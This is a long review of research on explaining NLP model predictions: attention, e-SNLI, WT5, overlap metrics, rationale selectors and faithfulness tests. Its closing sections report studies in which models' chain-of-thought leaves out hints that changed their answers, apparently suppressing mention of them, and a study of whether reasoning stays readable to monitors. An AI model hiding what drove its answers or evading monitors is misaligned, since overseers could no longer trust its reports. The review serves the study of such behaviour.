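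Unlike human highlights, these tests at least involve the model's behaviour. But Goodhart's law applies here too, because Xie and colleagues judged the result mainly by the measures they had trained for. They also found that the goals conflict, since models trained for several at once did worse on each than models trained for that one alone. Consistency, which requires similar explanations for texts that the model represents similarly, did the most harm, and training for it alone reduced accuracy on IMDb by 7.8 points.

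They chose not to train on human highlights, partly because of Ferreira and colleagues' results, but they measured how well attention agreed with such highlights on film reviews. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, average attention scored 0.68, attention trained for sufficiency 0.72, and attention trained for simulatability 0.78. Attention trained for consistency scored only 0.53. They hadn't trained any of these models to match the highlights, so imitation can't explain the higher scores, though it could explain those of Strout and colleagues' classifier.

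## WT5, a model trained to answer and then explain

A highlight can only point to words already in the input. To train a model that states its reasons in sentences, researchers need many reasons written by people. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected more than half a million of them in *e-SNLI*. Narang and colleagues later used this collection to train WT5, a language model that gives a label and then explains it.

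### Half a million written explanations

The explanations are for sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and a crowd worker explained it by writing, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

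The workers saw the correct label, marked the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote a sentence using at least half of those words. Some filled in a template such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these templates and had workers replace 11% of the explanations. In their final count, 9.62% of the explanations were still wrong, including 19.55% of those for entailment. An entailed hypothesis often just repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

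### Explaining after the label or before it

Camburu and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict and explain in two orders. In the first, the network chooses a label and then generates an explanation that starts from it. Training minimises

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises differences from the worker's explanation, and α, which they set to 0.6, balances the two.

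In the second order, one network generates an explanation from the sentence pair, and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues themselves judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs and gave partial credit to those that stated some of the necessary reasons. For the network that predicts first, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly.

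| Model | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | none generated |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Adding explanations after the label did not reduce label accuracy, but about two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. Networks that explained first gave better explanations and slightly less accurate labels. The order may not account for the whole difference, because these networks were trained only on explanations, while Camburu and colleagues had selected the network that labeled first for its label accuracy.

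Another advantage of explaining first is that the explanation must have caused the label, because the second network receives nothing else as input. Camburu and colleagues say this gives more grounds to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons.

However, an explanation can cause a label through its form rather than its content. Given only the workers' explanations, a network labelled 96.83% of the test pairs correctly, since phrases like "doesn't mean" and "at the same time" tend to go with particular labels. In one test pair, the premise has a doctor and an assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis has a man eating. The generated explanation said that a person can't look at "a medical and a book at the same time". Camburu and colleagues gave this nonsensical explanation no credit, but the second network still predicted "contradiction" from it.

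They also tested whether shortcuts could produce good explanations. A network given only the hypothesis can label about two-thirds of SNLI correctly, because words like "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. When they trained such a network to generate explanations, only about 7 in 100 were correct, whereas a similar network labeled 66 of the same 100 examples correctly. So a correct explanation nearly always requires the premise. But a network given both sentences could still choose its label from the word "sleeping" and use the premise only to write the explanation.

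### The argument for WT5

Narang and colleagues cite work by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith as evidence that attention is unreliable. They then compare models to people, who are also black boxes but can explain their judgements, and say they aim to train models to communicate better.

This holds attention weights and trained explanations to different standards. Jain and Wallace criticised attention because a classifier's output often didn't depend on where the weight fell. WT5 generates its label before its explanation, so the label can't depend on the explanation's text.

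### How the training works

WT5 stands for "Why, T5?". T5 is a transformer that Google pretrained on a large collection of web text, and it treats every task as turning one text into another. To classify a review, it generates the word "negative". Adding an explanation therefore requires no new components, only a longer target text. These made-up examples follow WT5's format:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
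| sentiment: My husband fell asleep, and the acting was terrible. | negative |
| explain sentiment: My husband fell asleep, and the acting was terrible. | negative explanation: the acting was terrible |
| explain nli premise: A man is cooking dinner. hypothesis: A man is asleep. | contradiction explanation: A man cannot sleep and cook at the same time. |

The model adds an explanation when its input starts with the word "explain". Narang and colleagues could therefore train one model on examples with and without explanations. This is useful because many datasets have labels for every example but explanations for few or none.

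The model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it:

p(label, explanation | input) = p(label | input) × p(explanation | label, input)

The model has already chosen the label when it starts explaining. The explanation may still draw on the same internal information that produced the label, but the formula doesn't require it to.

Training raises the probability of the explanation a person wrote. Suppose that in the review above, the words "fell asleep" pushed the model towards "negative", but the annotator marked "the acting was terrible". If the model gives each of the annotator's four words a probability of 0.4, the penalty is −4 ln 0.4, or about 3.7. The penalty shrinks as the model gives those words more probability, and would grow if the model shifted probability to "my husband fell asleep", even though that is the true cause here.

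WT5 was therefore trained to imitate human-written explanations, and raters scored only the finished model. Narang and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by its label accuracy, so WT5's high ratings can't come from optimising for ratings. But people had written the explanations to support the correct label, so a model that imitates them well should also score well with raters who judge whether an explanation supports a label.

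### Two kinds of explanation

Narang and colleagues used four datasets. Two of them, e-SNLI and CoS-E, have written explanations. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The other two, Movie Reviews and MultiRC, have highlights. Movie Reviews contains film reviews with the telling passages marked. In MultiRC, the model reads a passage and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is true.

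WT5 generates its highlights as text, writing the label first and then the supporting passages one by one. Narang and colleagues searched the input for each passage and ignored the few that didn't occur there. The same model can therefore produce both highlights and free-text explanations.

The versions of Movie Reviews and MultiRC came from the benchmark introduced in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark scores highlights by their overlap with the passages that people marked, and by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion tests for faithfulness. Narang and colleagues reported only the overlap.

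### What raters thought of the explanations

For each dataset, Narang and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 of WT5's explanations, with five raters for each. An explanation counted as correct if most of the five said it supported the predicted label. Each batch of ten examples came with a question whose answer was known, and a new rater replaced anyone who got that question wrong. Raters judged the datasets' own explanations in the same way.

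The table gives the percentage counted as correct for WT5-11B, the 11-billion-parameter model. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these percentages.

| Dataset | WT5-11B | Dataset's own explanations | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90 | 78 | +12 | +2 to +22 |
| CoS-E | 30 | 16 | +14 | +2 to +26 |
| Movie Reviews | 94 | 99 | −5 | −10 to 0 |
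| MultiRC | 50 | 51 | −1 | −15 to +13 |

For e-SNLI, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is 2.3 times that, which would happen by chance about one time in 50 if the two sets of explanations were equally good. The calculation treats the two sets as independent samples and ignores differences between groups of raters, so the true uncertainty could be somewhat smaller or larger.

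Narang and colleagues write that the ratings were similar on every dataset except e-SNLI, although the gap on CoS-E is slightly bigger than the one on e-SNLI. They conclude that WT5-11B both classifies and explains at a human or superhuman level. The claim about classifying is reasonable for these datasets, but the claim about explaining depends heavily on what the model was compared with.

Raters accepted only 16% of the explanations in the CoS-E dataset. One question asks what you fill with ink to print, and the dataset's explanation for the answer "printer" is "health complications". Raters accepted 30% of WT5's explanations, and Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's poor quality probably accounts for the gap.

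Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model. They showed it between 8 and 24 examples from a dataset and asked raters to choose between its explanation and the dataset's human-written one. On CoS-E, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation in 44.8% of cases and the dataset's in 20.3%. On e-SNLI, they preferred GPT-3's in 24.8% and the dataset's in 63.6%. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the examples with explanations they had carefully written themselves, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation on e-SNLI in 40.7% of cases and the dataset's in 49.6%.

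The low ratings on MultiRC probably come from the rating procedure. MultiRC questions require information from several sentences, but raters saw one highlighted sentence at a time, which may not have looked like a sufficient reason by itself. The instructions also told raters to search for sentences and not to read the whole passage. The procedure also can't detect missing highlights, so a model that marks one obviously negative phrase in a film review could score as well as one that marks every negative phrase.

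The figure of 78% for e-SNLI's own explanations seems about right. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) asked raters to score how well these explanations justify their labels, from 0 to 100. The average score was 77.4. It was 87.9 for neutral pairs, 82.5 for contradictions and only 63.5 for entailment, where Camburu and colleagues had found the most errors. WT5's lead may therefore come largely from careless explanations in the dataset. Workers paid per explanation sometimes leave out a reason, while a model trained on hundreds of thousands of explanations learns what they usually contain.

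In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) repeated the e-SNLI comparison with new raters. For each of 100 sentence pairs, they collected five ratings of the explanations from WT5-11B, six other models and the dataset itself. The dataset's explanations ranked in the lower half, which agrees with Narang and colleagues' result, but no model's explanations were significantly better.

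Crowd workers didn't rate WT5's explanations significantly better than those of much weaker models. For a pair of sentences about an accordion player, one of the weaker models generated "a man can not be playing and a mime at the same time". WT5 gave the same reason in a grammatical sentence. Asking crowd workers a yes-or-no question may be too crude a test to separate good explanations from mediocre ones, in which case their answers are weak evidence that WT5 matches or beats people.

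### Why scores for shared wording mislead

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers also score explanations automatically by their overlap with human ones. For written explanations, the usual score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It takes the shares p₁ to p₄ of the generated text's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also appear in the human text, and combines them:

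BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

B is a penalty for texts that are too short, and people usually multiply the result by 100.

In the earlier pair, the premise is that a man is cooking dinner and the hypothesis is that a man is asleep. Suppose the human explanation is "a man cannot sleep and cook at the same time" and a model generates "a man cannot sleep and run at the same time". The model's explanation matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 66, even though neither the premise nor the hypothesis mentions running. "Someone asleep is not cooking" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no words with the human explanation.

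Narang and colleagues scored highlights with token F1, which measures how well the tokens the model highlighted match the ones people marked. Scores here range from 0 to 100.

| | e-SNLI (BLEU) | CoS-E (BLEU) | Movie Reviews (F1) | MultiRC (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.5 | 0.51 | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| WT5-11B | 33.7 | 5.17 | 31.5 | 76.9 |

WT5 scores higher than people on all four datasets, but the ratings don't show a corresponding advantage. On MultiRC, WT5's overlap score was 25 points higher than people's, but raters accepted its highlights about as often as the dataset's. On Movie Reviews, raters accepted slightly fewer of WT5's highlights than of the dataset's.

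The human scores measure how closely one person's explanation matches other people's, and people word the same reason differently. A model trained on all the e-SNLI workers' explanations generates the most typical wording, which is likely to be closer to any given worker's than another worker's would be. Narang and colleagues interpret the scores similarly, saying that WT5's explanations are probably not better than people's and that the model has learned some spurious characteristics of the datasets.

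Camburu and colleagues had already met this problem. Their network that predicts first had a BLEU score of 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 they measured between workers' explanations, even though only about a third of its explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on their own judgements.

The human score for Movie Reviews is just as hard to interpret. Narang and colleagues got 29.1 by marking reviews themselves and comparing their marks with the dataset's. Annotators hired by DeYoung and colleagues scored about 80 on the same kind of reviews when compared with their own group's majority. Counting each annotator's choices towards that majority raises the score, but the difference still suggests that 29.1 mostly reflects different ideas of what to mark.

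BLEU scores depend even on the software used to compute them. Schuff and colleagues recalculated BLEU for WT5-11B's e-SNLI explanations and got 29.0, while Narang and colleagues had reported 33.7 for the same model. Schuff and colleagues also found that models differing by up to 10 BLEU points did not differ significantly in human ratings.

Good explanations often get low scores. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, give the example of a picture of a happy girl. "She has a big smile" and "her team just scored a goal" may both be correct explanations, but they give different reasons, so one would score poorly against the other even if the metric recognised synonyms. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that people approved of a noticeable share of explanations with low BLEU scores on ECQA, a dataset made to improve on CoS-E. BERTScore, which compares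 vectors instead of exact words, reduced the disagreement with raters but didn't remove it.

BLEU means little for a model that has not learned to imitate the reference explanations. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, prompted four language models, including GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to explain e-SNLI pairs. The models scored between 3 and 5 BLEU, compared with 22 for Camburu and colleagues' 2018 LSTM. The newer models had not trained on e-SNLI's typical wording, and the prompts told them not to reveal the label, which the workers' explanations usually do.

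Dhaini and colleagues also report some evidence for overlap scores. Explanations with higher scores helped other classifiers more when added to their input. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised the average accuracy of four small classifiers by up to 19 percentage points, and the workers' explanations raised it by about 29. But the wording of the workers' explanations reveals the label, so their larger gain doesn't show that they are better explanations.

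Some researchers now use other models in place of raters. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, compared four such measures with human judgements of explanations from 13 models. The best was a version of T5 trained on people's decisions about whether explanations were acceptable. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, had 48 people rate explanations of e-SNLI pairs, and found only weak or negative correlations between these ratings and a language model's. This was a hard test because the study compared ordinary and compressed versions of the same models.

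### Learning from few explanations

Narang and colleagues tested how many human explanations WT5-11B needed by removing most of them from the training data and keeping all the labels. With only 100 explanations from e-SNLI, its BLEU score fell but stayed above the previous record of 27.6. On CoS-E the score barely changed, but it was only about 5, so this tells us little. They also read the CoS-E explanations and thought they were as good as those of the fully trained model.

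Highlights were harder to learn. With 100 annotated film reviews, the overlap score fell almost to zero. On MultiRC, the model did reasonably well with 10,000 annotated examples but scored zero with fewer.

T5 could learn what an e-SNLI explanation looks like from a hundred examples, but not much about why dogs don't sleep while they run. It presumably learned that kind of thing during pretraining, and mainly learned from the explanations when to use it. This would also explain why highlights took longer to learn, since copying out several passages is less like ordinary writing.

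Marasović and colleagues also reduced the number of labels, training models on 48 examples in total. The table shows their results on e-SNLI. The models in the first three rows are versions of T5. Raters judged only explanations of correct labels.

| Model | Label accuracy | Average rating of explanations (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters | 79.2% | 16.7 |
| 770 million parameters | 84.8% | 32.7 |
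| 2.8 billion parameters | 87.4% | 41.6 |
| GPT-3 | 65.4% | 42.4 |
| Dataset's own explanations | | 77.4 |

Larger models gave much better explanations, although even the best model's explanations were far worse than the dataset's own. GPT-3's explanations had the highest ratings, but its answers were the least accurate, so doing a task well and justifying the answers well are partly separate abilities.

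More recently, Yang and colleagues trained T5 and OLMo-7B, an open language model, on up to 128 examples per label and tested them on 19 other datasets. The models performed about as well as those trained on a full dataset. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the choice of examples from it. Current language models don't need training on a dataset of explanations to produce them. Wang and colleagues obtained explanations from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

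### Explaining new datasets

WT5 could also explain its predictions on datasets without any human explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on a mixture of e-SNLI, which has explanations, and MultiNLI, which has only labels but poses the same task for many more kinds of text. When they then put the word "explain" before MultiNLI examples, raters accepted 82% of the resulting explanations. The researchers did the same with Movie Reviews and a larger collection of reviews from IMDb, and raters accepted 94%.

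In 2018, Camburu and colleagues' network scored only 1.92% on MultiNLI, and most of its explanations were nonsense or off topic. This figure isn't strictly comparable with WT5's, because Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations themselves and their network had never trained on MultiNLI, whereas WT5 had learned from its labels. But the gap is far too large for these differences alone to explain, and pretraining is the most likely reason for it.

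The method also worked on Amazon reviews of products such as shoes and printer ink, where WT5 marked an average of 2.2 passages per review. Transfer from e-SNLI to CoS-E, a different task, was less reliable. Narang and colleagues had to rewrite the CoS-E questions to look more like e-SNLI, and they present only selected examples. Even among those, the explanation for buying a bass fiddle at a music store is only that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

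These results show that WT5 learned to write suitable explanations for inputs unlike those it had seen explained, but not that the explanations describe how it chose its labels. In their conclusion, Narang and colleagues call their method only a surface-level improvement in interpretability and admit that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

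## Whether a written explanation reports the causes of the prediction

WT5's training doesn't require its explanation to describe how it chose the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large model could learn to label texts and imitate human explanations just as well without using the same information for both. They devised two tests that might detect such a model, and T5, the model behind WT5, passed both.

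### Noise and shared inputs

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter version of T5 to generate a label and an explanation together. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, one with three answer choices per question and one with five.

The noise test added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and gradually increased it. If the labels had got much worse while the explanations stayed good, or the other way round, the model would probably be producing them by different processes. The automatic score for the explanations comes from two more copies of T5, both trained to find the correct answer, one from the input alone and one from the input and a human explanation. The score is the accuracy of the copy given an explanation minus the accuracy of the copy given only the input.

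One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave passable explanations, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it produced fragments like "a hamburger is a hamburger". This was typical of the three-choice questions. Label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Results were similar on the other two datasets.

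The other test was whether labels and explanations depend on the same words. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to find the input words that most affected the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, retrained the model on the masked text, and measured the quality of its explanations. They also masked the words that most affected the explanation and measured label accuracy. Explanation quality and label accuracy each fell more than when random words were masked.

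They describe these properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If an explanation reports what caused the label, then destroying those causes should damage both the label and the explanation. But two outputs can depend on the same input without sharing any reasoning. For example, one network could be trained only to label and a separate one only to imitate human explanations. Enough noise would make the hamburger question unreadable to both networks, so they would fail at about the same point. Both would also depend on "hamburger" and "friends", because those words matter to the question. The pair could therefore pass both tests even though the explaining network had no access to the labelling network's reasoning.

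Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the thresholds for calling the two outputs similar were loose. The quality score is also a weak point, because even without noise T5's explanations scored −0.9 on e-SNLI and about −6 on both versions of CoS-E, so they made the other model slightly worse at finding the answer.

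In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) examined scores that measure how much an explanation helps an observer guess the label. They reason that a reliable score should be highest when the "explanation" just restates the predicted label, since nothing could be more consistent with it. Existing scores didn't meet this and two other requirements, because the observer models' knowledge from pretraining obscured the explanation's contribution. Chan and colleagues developed a version without pretraining that did considerably better. But restating the label gives no reason for the prediction, so even a perfect score of this kind can't show that an explanation gives the real reason.

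### Letting the classifier see only the explanation

One remedy is to have a second network choose the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues did this on e-SNLI and lost little accuracy, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it works much less well on CoS-E. The table shows how often a classifier that saw only an explanation (and, for CoS-E, the answer choices) chose the correct answer.

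| Dataset | Human explanations | Explanations from a network trained only to explain | Explanations from the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 84.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 68.6% | 45.5% | 53.2% |

A network has to predict an answer, at least implicitly, before it can generate an explanation that supports it. The network trained only to generate explanations was never trained to predict the answers, which is probably why its results were worse.

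Even human explanations often left out information that the classifier needed from the question. When the classifier could also see the question, its accuracy with human explanations rose by 1.1 percentage points on e-SNLI, 5.6 on the three-choice questions and 12.2 on the five-choice ones. One person explained the hamburger answer by writing, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This makes sense next to the question, but a classifier that sees only the explanation and the answer choices has to guess the question. The e-SNLI annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations, so adding the question improved accuracy less on that dataset.

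The remedy also leaves part of the decision unexplained. If the first network picks "have fun" because of a shortcut and then writes a sensible argument for it, the argument does cause the second network's answer, but the reader learns nothing about the shortcut.

### Selecting words first

Researchers had already built highlight models on the same principle. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network, the selector, to choose words from a review, and a second, the predictor, to predict ratings from only those words. They used beer reviews whose writers had rated features such as the beer's look, smell and feel in the mouth. The networks learned from the ratings, without any human highlights. Training minimises the expected value of

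cost = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where ŷ and y are the predicted and true ratings, and zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises long selections. The third counts the places where a selected stretch begins or ends. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review add 2 to this count, while five scattered words add 10, so the selector learns to prefer phrases.

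Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. For the beer's look, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences marked as being about look, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that highlighted a similar number of words. The figures for smell were 95.1% and 88.4%.

These percentages measure agreement with people. The argument for faithfulness comes from the design, because the predictor can't use words it never receives. An attention heatmap doesn't guarantee that the predictor ignored the words with low weights.

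The design suits reviews because the reason for a rating is usually a phrase in the review. It suits reasoning tasks less well because the reason for an answer often isn't in the text. A selector can pick out "child" and "daughter" from an e-SNLI pair, but the predictor still has to infer that a child needn't be a daughter, and the highlight doesn't show that inference.

### Labels carried in code

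A selection can also reveal the label to the predictor without containing any evidence for it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then determine the label from which of the two words it received. A one-word selection can therefore produce perfect predictions without explaining why a text is negative or positive.

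The researchers added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this network does badly. With the first-word, last-word code, nearly all the evidence stays among the words left out, so the third network does well and the selector is penalized. For one review of an ugly beer, the method of Lei and colleagues had selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. The new method selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". It doesn't rule out every code, because a selector could include all the evidence and still signal the label by adding a comma.

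Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in trained models. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words and had it predict the model's output. For models built like those of Lei and colleagues, it was correct 69.1% of the time on IMDb, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on AG News, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, a later method that trains the selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. Counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and selected words also predicted the labels better when taken from the selected text than from the whole text.

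Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used a code, because the position of the selected text can reveal the label without one. If people who like a film tend to give their verdict at the end of a review and people who dislike it tend to start with theirs, the verdict's position would reveal the label even when the verdict was selected for what it says.

They describe another failure that needs no code. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to treat the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, and has learned from human highlights which words look like good reasons. It can decide the review is negative because of "Iran" but highlight "disappointed" for the predictor. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor read, but the selector had already made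 the decision for a different reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest an alternative in which a classifier first predicts a label from the whole text. A selector then picks out evidence for that prediction, and the classifier checks that the selected words alone lead to the same label. This supports a more modest claim, that the selected words are enough for the label.

### Inserting a word and looking for it

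Researchers can test explanations without redesigning the model by changing the input in a way that changes the prediction, then checking whether the new explanation mentions the change. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using the same size of T5 that Wiegreffe and colleagues had tested. They inserted a word or short phrase into the input and counted the new explanation as unfaithful if the label changed but the explanation mentioned none of the inserted words.

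In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument. The model labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" neutral, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When Atanasova and colleagues changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the hypothesis, the label became "contradiction", which is reasonable. The explanation should have mentioned the colour, but it was "A man is not a tall person."

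They used a second T5 model to propose up to 16 insertions for each example, and also tried up to 16 random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows the combined results for the set-up closest to WT5, a joint model whose explanation follows from its label. In the ComVE dataset, the model must decide which of two sentences goes against common sense.

| Dataset | Some insertion changed the label | Share of those where the explanation left it out | Share of all examples |
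|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 64% | 49% | 31% |
| CoS-E | 57% | 86% | 49% |
| ComVE | 58% | 74% | 43% |

A model can therefore pass both tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues even if its explanations often leave out a word that changed its label. Atanasova and colleagues also tried using separate networks for explaining and labelling, including a set-up that explains first. No set-up was consistently more faithful than the others, although the labelling network could still see the original input in the versions with separate networks.

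The percentages in the last column show how often a search through many insertions finds a failure, not how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues note that a longer search might find more failures. The insertion may also have worked indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to a different part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because inserting it changed the label. Passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful, since one that simply copies the hypothesis will contain any word inserted there.

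In their second test, Atanasova and colleagues turn the model's explanation into a new input. The model labelled one pair of sentences "neutral" and explained that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". When given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it chose "entailment", so the reason it had given for "neutral" led it to a different label. The researchers could build such inputs for about four in ten e-SNLI examples, and the label changed in roughly a fifth of those. On ComVE, they could build them for every example, and the label changed in 23% to 40%, depending on the set-up.

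### Hints and chain-of-thought

Newer language models usually write their reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning may influence the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of such reasoning, which Parcalabescu and Frank describe and repeat. The researcher adds something to the prompt that favours a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user or worked examples where the correct option is always A. The reasoning fails the test if the answer changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the addition.

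In a simplified example by Parcalabescu and Frank, a model must choose whether 3! (three factorial) is 3 or 6, and the prompt includes a suggestion that it is 3. The model writes that 3! = 3 and chooses 3. A reader would take this for an arithmetic mistake and wouldn't learn that the suggestion caused the model's choice.

The test covered 11 open models, with 100 e-SNLI examples each. Models tuned for chat passed on 18% to 47% of examples, and their untuned versions on 1% to 6%. GPT-2, by far the weakest model, passed on all of them because it hardly reacts to anything inserted in the prompt. A pass rate over all examples therefore depends on both how easily a model is influenced and how often it reports that influence. Later studies mostly count only the cases where a hint changed the answer.

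Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, do better on this measure. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results later in 2025, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation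 reports what influenced the answer.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Among hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for consistency hints, which make it look as if the model has already given a particular answer. It was 53.9% for hints that state the user's opinion.

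A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it. The difference could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, users who see only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

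These rates also depend on who or what judges the cases. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences in these rates between models or studies therefore mean little.

How often a model reports a hint can also depend on whether the hint is right. Young writes that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model given a correct hint might have found the answer by itself on that attempt, leaving no influence to report. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this problem by giving only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.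 The score is the share of hint-induced errors in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested whether models hide their use of a hint when they have the chance. Eleven models received hints in coded form, such as a sum to work out. Some hints were so hard that a model had to write out the decoding, while others were easy enough to decode silently. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they didn't need to. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from the later stages of training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning.

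Similar problems occur without artificially inserted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary benchmark questions, such as giving the same answer to two opposite questions with a different argument each time. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, its arguments can't both be the real reason. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less than other models, but still did so.

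### Consistency or causes

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all of these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The researcher changes an input and checks whether the outputs are consistent, without looking at what happens inside the model. The answer and the explanation could come from different internal processes and still be consistent, or from the same process and be inconsistent.

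Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can disagree widely. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 100% on the test with biased prompts and 0% on one where the researcher replaces the model's reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. Neither change affects GPT-2's answers, which counts as faithful on the first test and unfaithful on the second.

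*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations that consist of edits. Models edited an input to change their own prediction, and the researchers checked whether it changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the paper concludes that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. But replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would change the label of almost any competent classifier, so a model could succeed by being good at the task, without any information about what causes its own predictions. Larger models' edits also matched human highlights more closely, which fits this interpretation.

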